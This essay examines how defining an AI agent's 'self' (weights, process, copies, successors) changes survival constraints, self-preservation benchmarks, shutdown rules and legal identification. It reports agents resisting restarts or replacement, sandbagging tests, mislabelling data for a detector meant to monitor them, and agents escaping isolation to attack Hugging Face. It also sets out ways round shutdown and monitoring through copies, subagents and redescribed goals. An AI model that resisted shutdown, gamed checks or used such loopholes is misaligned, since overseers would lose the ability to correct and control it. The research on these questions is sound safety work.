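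$$1 - (1 - 0.063)^{10} \approx 0.48$$

This agent would obstruct most of the maintenance and still exceed the bound almost tenfold. An agent taught that "I" refers to its weights would not need to do anything to meet the same bound, because the file on the backup disk already keeps its risk at about 0.01. The definition of "I" would therefore determine which agent had trouble meeting the bound.

It is also uncertain whether the models would act as they answered, because they had no tools or access to their own weights, and each scenario was a single message with a short list of options. Hao and Ho trained each version once, with one random seed and a small set of dialogues built from templates, so they don't know how much the results would change if they repeated the training, or whether further training would erase the definitions. They cite the agreement between five models as partial reassurance.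 This is reasonable for the weights and instance results, but less so for copying, where Gemma's result was the opposite.

It is also unclear whether these answers reveal a view of the self at all. A model that has read hundreds of times that it ends when its parameters are gone might refuse to delete them because refusal seems to be the answer that fits. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, Konrad altered the internal activity of three open models and asked them to report on the resulting emotion-like states. When the prompt included examples from the wrong source, the reports shifted towards the answers in those examples. Konrad concludes that such reports are evidence about how a model behaves in a particular prompt, and not by themselves evidence of a self-model. The distinction may not matter much to a company worried about maintenance, since a model that blocks a restart only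 to stay in character still disrupts that maintenance.

*Functional Selves and AI Welfare* proposes tests that rely less on what a model says. Researchers could move an agent to a different system, or split it into branches, and see whether its behaviour towards itself changes as its memories and goals change. They could also check whether it keeps a commitment with no current instruction to do so and something to lose by it. An agent that approves a copy in a hypothetical scenario, and gives up nothing by doing so, meets neither condition.

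No independent team seems to have repeated Hao and Ho's experiment yet. At the end of November 2026, Gorbachev wrote in *Compound Agents Agenda* that it was far from clear what an agent's "self" would consist of, and that there had not been many experiments. Hao and Ho acknowledge that Douglas and colleagues had earlier used system prompts to give models different boundaries for the self, and had found that this affected results on a test of misaligned behaviour.

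*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest independent support for the successor results. The researchers showed 23 models each proposed software upgrade twice. In one version the model is the system already in use, and in the other it is the proposed replacement, which always scores slightly better on average. A model shows self-preservation if it recommends keeping the old system when it is that system, and switching when it is the replacement. Across 1,000 upgrades, the rate of self-preservation ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 78% for a version of Grok 4, and 13 of the 23 models were above 40%.

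They then told two versions of one Qwen model that the replacement was a fine-tuned version of the old system. The rate fell by 8.7 points, from 76.6%, in the version that answers directly, and by 16.5 points, from 33.2%, in the version that reasons first. The first result is more reliable because the reasoning version's rate had a standard deviation of about 15 points between runs. Describing the replacement this way therefore seems to make the models more likely to accept it, but telling them to accept replacement had a much larger effect, lowering the rates by 44.5 and 30 points.

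Models that answered under their real names showed a pattern similar to the one seen with the family definition. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed to be replaced by Gemini 3 Pro 89% of the time, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27% of the time, even though Claude had the stronger results. Migliarini and colleagues can't tell whether this comes from what the models know about product families or from deliberate training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to almost any replacement, including some with lower scores, so its very low rate may reflect deference more than good judgment.

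### Whose shutdown counts in an evaluation

Measuring self-preservation requires first defining the self. Migliarini's group define it as the agent's operational identity in a given context, which in practice means the role in the prompt. It couldn't mean the weights, because the old system and its replacement run on the same weights, and a model that identified with them would have no stake in the decision.

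*SurvAIval*, the Carnegie Mellon benchmark from November 2026, defines self-preservation in more detail, as an agent preventing, delaying or reversing its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining for any reason. The definition excludes checking the facts first, trying a legitimate lesser remedy, refusing to take part in the scenario, and doing poor work throughout.

This list combines changes that would end an agent under some identity criteria but not others. For example, retraining ends an agent defined as its weights, but not one defined as its model family. In Hao and Ho's experiment, models trained to use "I" for their family were the most willing to accept new parameters and the least willing to see their series retired. They might do well on the benchmark's retraining scenarios, but none of its nine types of decision covers the retirement of a whole series.

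When an agent is asked to shut down a different agent, someone has to decide whether that counts as its "own" termination. *SurvAIval* counts resistance as self-preservation only if the two agents are connected, and gives three examples of the other agent: a subagent, another instance of the same model, and an agent that is deciding whether to keep the first one. Another instance is a copy, and a subagent is a little like a successor. The third example doesn't depend on identity, because an agent benefits from protecting an evaluator that favors it, however the agent's identity is defined.

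How evaluators define an agent's "self" affects how they classify some fairly serious behaviour. When agents in these scenarios showed self-preservation, they intervened directly in 70% of cases. If only the running instance counts as the self, an agent that defends another instance is protecting somebody else. Potter and colleagues, who had earlier studied agents that protect their peers, called this "peer-preservation". An evaluator who used this narrower definition would report less self-preservation for the same actions.

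Some evidence suggests that agents distinguish themselves from their peers. *SurvAIval* includes pairs of scenarios in which an agent faces the same decision with different consequences. In one pair, the agent labels transcripts to train a deception detector. It mislabelled deceptive transcripts 21% of the time when the detector would monitor the agent itself, and 7% of the time when it would monitor a peer or a human employee. In another pair, the agent deliberately failed a short test in 24% of runs when doing well would get it replaced and its weights deleted, compared with 5% when doing well had no such consequence.

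In the benchmark's central set of scenarios, agents also blocked the outcome their user needed less often when they faced a restricted mode that kept their configuration and data (12% of runs) than when they faced permanent deletion (24%). The drop came mainly from cases in which agents mentioned their own fate. Cases in which they mentioned the task stayed at the same level, which suggests that replacing deletion with a milder alternative does little to reduce blocking when an agent's main concern is unfinished work.

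The definition also excludes much of the behavior that a survival constraint would produce. *SurvAIval* counts behavior as self-preservation only when the user would be better served by the agent's shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. The benchmark lists copying itself among the ways an agent can intervene, so it would count an agent that copied itself to escape a shutdown the company wanted. It would not count an agent that made the same copy to survive a power cut, which the company's constraint encourages.

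Even with all these rules, behaviour that protects something else can be labelled self-preservation. In one matched pair of scenarios, a plan to cut costs would remove the agent in one and an ordinary software tool in the other. The benchmark recorded self-preservation in 51% of runs when the agent was at risk and 64% when the tool was. None of these agents mentioned their own fate, and the tool does not count as the agent under any criterion.

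## Can the fatal state be defined so that it cannot be met cheaply?

Evaluators who score self-preservation and companies that limit the risk of termination both have to say when an agent has ended. Each criterion so far has either left an easy way to comply or counted ordinary maintenance as fatal. One response is to leave the event undefined, as Cohen and colleagues do with the agent's destruction. They call their neutrality "an important feature of the work".

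### Leaving "destruction" undefined

They consider a second definition besides the one on which all future rewards are zero: an agent counts as destroyed when its future observations and rewards no longer depend on what it does. Either definition could be too narrow, because the event might become impossible for some odd reason unrelated to the agent's abilities. Suppose the company's accounting script credits the agent with a tiny reward in every period, whether or not anything is running. The agent's future rewards can then never all be zero, so nothing could destroy it under the zero-reward definition. Either definition could also be too weak, as their example of a copy on another machine shows.

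Their theorem avoids these problems because the proof never looks at what the event is. Suppose that the agent keeps reaching situations in which some course of action would bring the event about, within a fixed number of steps, with a probability of at least ε. An agent that explores enough to be optimal in the long run tries that course of action infinitely often. After n separate tries, the chance that the event still hasn't happened is at most

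$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

which shrinks towards zero. If ε is 0.01, for example, it is below 5% after 299 tries. The event could be the end of the original process, the end of the last copy, or a change in the colour of the server room. In each case it eventually happens, unless the opportunities for it dry up.

A constraint must specify whether its bound of 0.05 applies to the risk that the original process ends or to the risk that the last copy ends. A theorem that covers both events equally gives no reason to choose one over the other.

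Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent, called Mentee, that reduces the need for a definition. Mentee doesn't explore by itself. When it expects to learn enough, it hands control to a mentor, who could be human, and watches. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control. Its designers don't have to define destruction, but they do have to find a mentor they trust not to cause it. Mentee is a sensible way to avoid accidents during exploration, but it doesn't produce a probability that a company could check. It also wouldn't restrain an agent that already knew what copying does and had nothing left to explore.

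### Asking a person

The footnote by Cohen and colleagues, in which a person judges whether the agent seems to have been destroyed, would give a constraint one event to test. If h is the complete record of the agent's actions, observations and rewards, and h_{<t} is the part before time t, the event is the set

$$E = \{h : P(\text{yes} \mid h_{<t}) > 0.9 \text{ for some } t\}$$

where "yes" is the person's answer.

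Human judgment is attractive because people can deal with cases that nobody anticipated. A sensible person would see through the accounting script, and would probably accept that a process with all its memory intact had survived a two-minute restart. A list of rules would have to be very long to do as well.

But the threshold of 0.9 treats doubtful cases as non-fatal. Suppose the person is unsure about copies and would say "yes" half the time when the original process has stopped and a copy is still running. Since 0.5 is below 0.9, this outcome isn't fatal, and the risk with one copy is 0.42. If the company instead counted a history as fatal unless the person would answer "no" with probability above 0.9, the risk would be 0.65. People disagree about copies as much as philosophers do about teletransportation, so the company's choice of person would largely determine the answer.

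The words "for some t" also mean that a later restart doesn't remove a history from the set. If a server is down for a week and the person would have given up on the fifth day, the history stays in the set even if the staff restart the agent on the seventh. Applying the test only at the end of the run would fix this, but then the agent could stop in the second period and pass if somebody restored it in the tenth.

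The person can also be misled. The record contains only what the agent did and received, and nothing about the servers. If a weak model takes over the original's connection and keeps sending plausible reports, the record may never show that the original has gone. The definition is exact only because a complete description of the person's brain would fix the probabilities, and nobody has such a description. In practice, an agent planning ahead would need a model to predict the person's answers. It would then search for policies that this model predicts the person would approve, and it could easily find ones for which the prediction is wrong.

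### Systems that fall just outside a definition

In *Tackling the subagent problem*, Armstrong (2016) raises a similar problem for subagents, the other agents that an AI creates or recruits to do its work. He argues that an imperfect definition of a subagent just gives the AI a reason to create one that the definition doesn't cover. For example, a designer might try to rule out subagents by requiring that the AI have little influence on the world if it stopped. The AI then has a reason to build powerful subagents that would carefully undo their own work if anyone destroyed the AI. These subagents satisfy the rule but can act freely while the AI is running.

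*The subagent problem is really hard*, an earlier post in the same series, lists some awkward cases for defining a subagent, including a corporation, an employee, an idea that spreads through the population, and a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate. It discusses defining subagents as things that plan and react. For example, a meteor heading for Earth should have a large effect on the future unless a planning system diverts it. But an AI could program its subagents not to react in whatever way the definition described.

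In a 2016 post, Armstrong tries to measure how much a subagent decides for itself. An AI called Clippy wants a paperclip behind one of a hundred doors, and opening one door seals the rest. Clippy will be asleep when someone announces the location, but it can program a robot to go in its place. A robot that picks a door at random succeeds 1% of the time, and one that listens to the announcement always succeeds. The difference shows that the second robot is processing information. A robot with a bomb needs to process very little information to get past a human guard, while one that has to talk its way past needs to process much more. Armstrong thinks this approach will probably fail "without something more".

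The argument applies differently to a survival constraint, because an agent trying to meet it with the least effort looks for feeble systems that fall inside the definition. To get round a ban on subagents, the agent would instead look for capable systems outside it.

This makes "copy" a fairly robust term in a survival constraint. If a copy must have the same program, parameters and memory, a small model that only sends status messages doesn't qualify. The word "running" is weaker, because the agent could start six exact copies and give each one a second of computing time per period. Together with the original, they would bring the risk just inside the company's bound, but the copies would contribute almost nothing to the experiment. The same definition of "copy" would be nearly useless in a ban on copying, because an agent could change one of its 70 billion parameters and run a system that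 works just as well but isn't a copy. Requiring only 99% of the parameters to match would make evasion harder, but systems just below 99% would still be allowed.

"Successor" can be defined too broadly, so that a weak successor counts as the agent's survival, or too narrowly, so that a strong one escapes a ban if the agent hires it instead of building it. A commenter on the 2016 post suspects that stopping a superintelligent AI from creating subagents would be much harder than designing controls that give it no reason to create them, and Armstrong agrees.

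### Shutdown rules need the opposite definition

Anyone who wants to be able to switch an AI off must also decide what counts as the AI. In the four-stage model in *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), the AI acts, a human decides whether to request shutdown, the AI acts again, and a variable S records whether "the AI system (and any subagents)" has shut down. S is separate from the AI's second action because an AI that has already created uncooperative subagents may be unable to shut down even if it tries. In one example, a chatbot whose goal is to keep people talking to it responds to a shutdown request by opening a new chat window.

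They call an AI obedient if

$$P(S=0 \mid do(H=0)) = 1$$

Here H = 0 is a request to shut down, S = 0 means everything has stopped, and "do" means the request comes whatever the circumstances. This is an almost-sure constraint on continuing to run.

A broad definition of the agent makes a survival constraint easier to meet and this one harder. In the running example, seven copies, including the original, were just enough to satisfy the company. Suppose the company now orders the agent to shut down, and each process has an independent 0.02 chance of missing the order. The chance that all seven stop is

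$$0.98^7 \approx 0.87$$

so the agent has complied with the survival constraint by making itself harder to switch off. A careless company could hide this by counting any copy for survival and only the original process for shutdown. If the original then stopped and six copies ran on, the company would record both that its agent had survived and that it had shut down.

Carey and Everitt say that defining shutdown has received little attention. Pulling the plug works for simple systems, but it could be dangerous if the system runs an electricity network, and ineffective if the system has passed its work to other agents (they cite Orseau's work on slots). Ideally, they write, shutdown would end the agent's influence on the world and return control to the user. They also compare methods for making an AI accept shutdown. Utility indifference compensates the AI so that it doesn't mind whether it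 is asked to shut down. Such an AI doesn't prepare for the request, so it may create subagents that refuse to stop. Causal indifference, a variant, makes the AI plan for both possibilities without trying to influence which one occurs, which gives it a reason to avoid such subagents. The proofs for both methods assume that shutdown has already been defined correctly.

Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020) deals with successors and subagents separately. Its test case is a simulated agent that runs a car factory. The agent earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car until people press a button, after which it loses 2 points for each petrol car. A successor is what the agent becomes if its reward function changes. The agent avoids changes that would make its successor act differently and is indifferent to other changes. Before the button press, it would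 accept an increase from 1 to 1.5 points for electric cars, because petrol cars would still be the better choice, but it would refuse an increase to 2.

This is a more precise test of a successor than most, but a large enough bribe can overcome the protection it gives. When a character called the Bribal Cat offers extra petrol cars in return for removing the part of the reward function that makes the agent accept correction, the agent agrees for six cars. A penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function raises the bribe needed to about 5,000 cars. Holtman warns that too high a penalty would make the agent devote a lot of resources to protecting its reward function from unlikely dangers such as giant meteorites.

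Subagents are harder to handle. The factory agent can build a second petrol-car line with its own controller, which either obeys a stop signal or ignores it. Holtman adds a term to the reward function that makes the agent choose the controller that obeys. But the term has no effect if the second line makes only petrol engines, because the reward function counts finished cars. An engine factory that ignores the stop signal is the kind of near miss that Armstrong describes, and the agent can build one without looking for a loophole.

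According to Holtman, penalising every unstoppable subagent would require nearly watertight definitions of what counts as stopping and which subagents the agent created. One difficult case is a club that the agent starts and subsidises, whose members enjoy building petrol engines. After the button press the agent would probably end the subsidy, but it is unclear whether it should also disband the club or stop the members from starting another with their own money. One suggestion is to use property rights, so that "stopped" could mean that motion and energy use have fallen to a minimum in the parts of the world the agent owns. This would cover the engine factory but not a copy on a rented server. If a survival constraint used the same rule, the agent might count as alive because a cooling fan was still turning.

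### Do copies inherit a willingness to shut down?

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent can prefer a good ten-period run to a bad one but has no preference between a ten-period run and a three-period run, so it has less reason to resist an early shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents in small grid worlds where stepping on a button makes the game longer. The agents learned to do nearly as well as possible at each game length and showed almost no preference between lengths.

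An agent like this might still create other agents that resist shutdown. Thornley accepts that this is hard to rule out, but replies that exact copies, which are the easiest agents to make, would inherit the original's lack of preference. To make a capable agent that has such a preference, the original would probably have to run a training process, and would then face the problem of getting the new agent to do what it wants. Human overseers could also watch for attempts to create such agents more easily than for every possible form of resistance. And because the original won't give anything up to delay a shutdown, it won't give anything up to hide those attempts either.

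This reply works well for copies but less well for systems that already exist, because an agent can use another company's model or write a simple script without training anything. Altering a model may also be easier than the reply assumes. Hao and Ho changed how often models refused a restart by briefly fine-tuning them on 1,200 questions, although making such a change reliably, without harming a model's abilities, could be much harder.

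Copies would also inherit any troublesome disposition the original has, which works against the company. Suppose the agent believes that it is one running process and must keep its own risk of termination below 0.05. Six copies with the same belief would each try to protect a different server, so the maintenance staff would have to deal with seven obstructive processes, counting the original.

The length of a history also depends on what counts as the agent. If the original process stops in the third period and its copy runs until the tenth, the history could be three periods long or ten. This question doesn't arise in the grid worlds because each contains one agent and the game has a clear end.

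Lawmakers will have to define what counts as stopping an agent. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that stopping an agentic system at one point may leave it running elsewhere. Of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed, only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop or when the system may start again. Perez proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agentic system at each site where someone could halt it. Because this rule applies to sites, regulators can check the ones they know about without first deciding how many agents there are. In the United States, a bill introduced in July 2026 would require developers to be able to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down a covered AI system", according to Congressman Lieu's office. Someone applying such a law would need to know whether a full shutdown includes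 every copy.

### How lawyers and developers count AIs

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two legal tasks. "Thin" identification connects an AI's action to a responsible human, and can do so without settling whether the AI still exists. "Thick" identification sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can give each unit its own incentives.

They explain thick identification with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, this doesn't deter Betty, so the law needs to treat them as two agents. But if each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly take the punishment while Betty carries on, so the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both.

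By this test, the company's original process and its copy are one agent if either one finishing the experiment would satisfy the goals of both, and two if each has the goal of finishing it itself. The number of agents could therefore depend on whether the operator wrote "get the experiment finished" or "finish the experiment yourself". This makes sense for deterrence, but it would be an awkward basis for a survival constraint because a server log records processes, not their goals.

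Arbel's group list six obstacles to counting AIs in practice. Agents work in swarms, combine models from different companies, have their parts replaced gradually, and may exist only for a moment. People can copy only the weights, or also copy the standing instructions or the whole conversation. Behaviour is an unreliable guide to goals. The group therefore doubt that a model whose weights leak onto the internet has necessarily escaped. If the agent includes its memory and context, or wants to achieve its goals personally, the leaked copy may be a different agent.

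Their solution is an "algorithmic corporation", which AIs run and humans own. It can hold property and be sued, and it authorises each of its actions with a secure digital certificate. The AIs in charge have a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, because others might waste the corporation's money and computing power. A badly managed corporation eventually runs out of both and "dies", which would be easy to verify. But the corporation can continue after every AI in it has changed, so a survival constraint based on it would do little to preserve the AI process that originally ran it.

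Developers don't count their systems in a single way either. Arbel and his co-authors ask which Claude Anthropic is training to behave well: the base model, each fine-tuned version or each conversation. Anthropic treats the weights as the thing worth keeping when it promises to preserve them, but it names its products by a different rule. As Perez describes, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 were the same model, released in June 2026 with different safeguards. Fable had classifiers that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from both. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Fable returned worldwide on July 1 with a newly trained classifier. The withdrawal ended nothing if the agent is a set of stored weights, but it permanently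 ended the June version of Fable if the agent is the whole system that people used, including its classifiers.

Agents can also be counted more narrowly. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a test found a way to communicate, and 700 took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Each agent counted here was an individual worker in the test, so the count is much closer to instances than to models.

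### Three remedies and three ordinary events

A company might try to close the loopholes by combining several criteria, by having an outside monitor apply the definition, or by barring the agent from reasoning about its own existence. Three routine events are useful for testing these fixes. In a migration, the company stops the process and restarts it on another server with everything intact. In a restoration, the server fails after six periods and the staff restart the agent from a backup made after three, so it loses half its memory of the experiment. In a retraining, the company trains the model further on the early results, then starts the new version with the old notes and the same objective.

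For the combined criterion, suppose that a later system must have the same parameters, at least 90% of the memory and the same objective.

| Remedy | Migration | Restored backup | Retrained successor | Stops redefinition? | Stops copying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three criteria | Survives | Ends | Ends | Yes, if the company fixes the list | No |
| Any two of the three | Survives | Survives | Survives | Yes, if the company fixes the list | No |
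| Outside monitor | Depends on the definition | Depends on the definition | Depends on the definition | Yes, unless the agent misleads the monitor | Only if the definition excludes copies |
| Bar on self-reference | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | Only until the agent finds another description | No |

If the agent has to meet all the criteria, it ends as soon as it fails any of them. Its risk of ending is therefore at least as high as under the strictest single criterion, and meeting only the easiest one is no longer enough. But the agent may be unable to stay within the limit without interfering with routine work. Suppose a run has a 0.01 chance of total loss, a 0.08 chance of a restoration and a 0.15 chance of a retraining, and no run includes more than one of these. The risk is 0.24 if all three criteria must hold and 0.01 if any two are enough. The stricter rule gives the agent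 a reason to prevent retraining, while under the looser one, a small model that has the complete notes and the right objective but can't operate the equipment counts as a continuation of the agent.

Neither rule prevents copying, because an exact copy has the same parameters, memory and objective. The company could add that only one running system may meet the criteria, much like the uniqueness condition in Parfit's formula for personal identity. Copying would then be fatal, and so would a migration in which the old and new processes overlapped for a second. Anyone able to start a duplicate could also end the agent without touching it. Armstrong considers defining identity through the restrictions that led humans to develop one, such as having a single body that is hard to copy, but doubts that the definition would remain stable once those restrictions were gone.

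An outside monitor is the best protection against redefinition. If the company's staff use server records to decide whether the agent has ended, it doesn't matter what the agent thinks "I" means. But the monitor still needs a definition, and it can be wrong about the facts. Holtman mentions that a factory's sensors might count an object that only looks like a car, and a monitor could similarly mistake an imitation for a running agent. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face's security team stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four days to trace it. A monitor watching only Hugging Face's systems could have reported that the activity had ended, but it could not have determined whether the agents were still running.

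One of Holtman's designs would give a monitor some control over copies. A remote centre regularly sends the agent a signed message permitting it to continue, and the agent treats silence as an order to stop. If the company sent valid messages to only one server at a time, an unauthorised copy would stop by itself, provided it still checked the messages.

Barring the agent from thinking about its own existence is more ambitious. Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, wants an AI to value its continued operation only as far as it helps with the AI's final goal. If s and s′ are two states of the world that differ only in whether the AI is operating, the condition is

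$$U(s) - U(s') = G(s) - G(s')$$

where U is how much the AI values a state and G is how far the state achieves its goal. Since staying in operation often does help, Mao adds a rule that excludes "I continue to exist" from the variables the AI can use in planning.

Mao acknowledges that a capable AI could avoid the rule by bringing the same idea back under another name, such as "task continuity" or "operational integrity". Mao calls this "circumvention through redescription" and leaves it as an open problem. Excluding every planning variable that rises and falls with the AI's own operation, whatever its name, might prevent this, but in the running example it would also exclude the number of readings taken. While the original process is the only one running the experiment, that number depends on whether the process is operating, and an agent that couldn't consider the readings couldn't plan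 the experiment.

Redescription would also weaken one of Mao's safeguards, watching the AI's output for self-preservation language. A plan to protect "task continuity" might not use any such language. Mao reports that fine-tuning on 500 synthetic examples shifted five measures of how a model writes about its own ending, but these measures can't show how it would plan. Mao also warns that a system could appear indifferent while still preferring to continue.

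Even if the bar worked perfectly, it would fit badly with a survival constraint, because an agent that can't consider its own existence can't estimate its risk of termination. The company would have to estimate it instead. The agent would probably cooperate with migrations, restorations and retraining whenever they helped the experiment, which is an advantage. But it would still have a good reason to make copies, because servers fail and a second process makes the experiment more likely to finish.

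The company could probably stop the agent from choosing a convenient identity by combining a fixed list of criteria with an outside monitor. Seven exact copies on independent servers would still meet the limit, with a risk just under 0.05, even though the original process would be as likely to stop as before. To prevent that, the company has to exclude copies explicitly and decide which restarts, moves and backups it will still allow.
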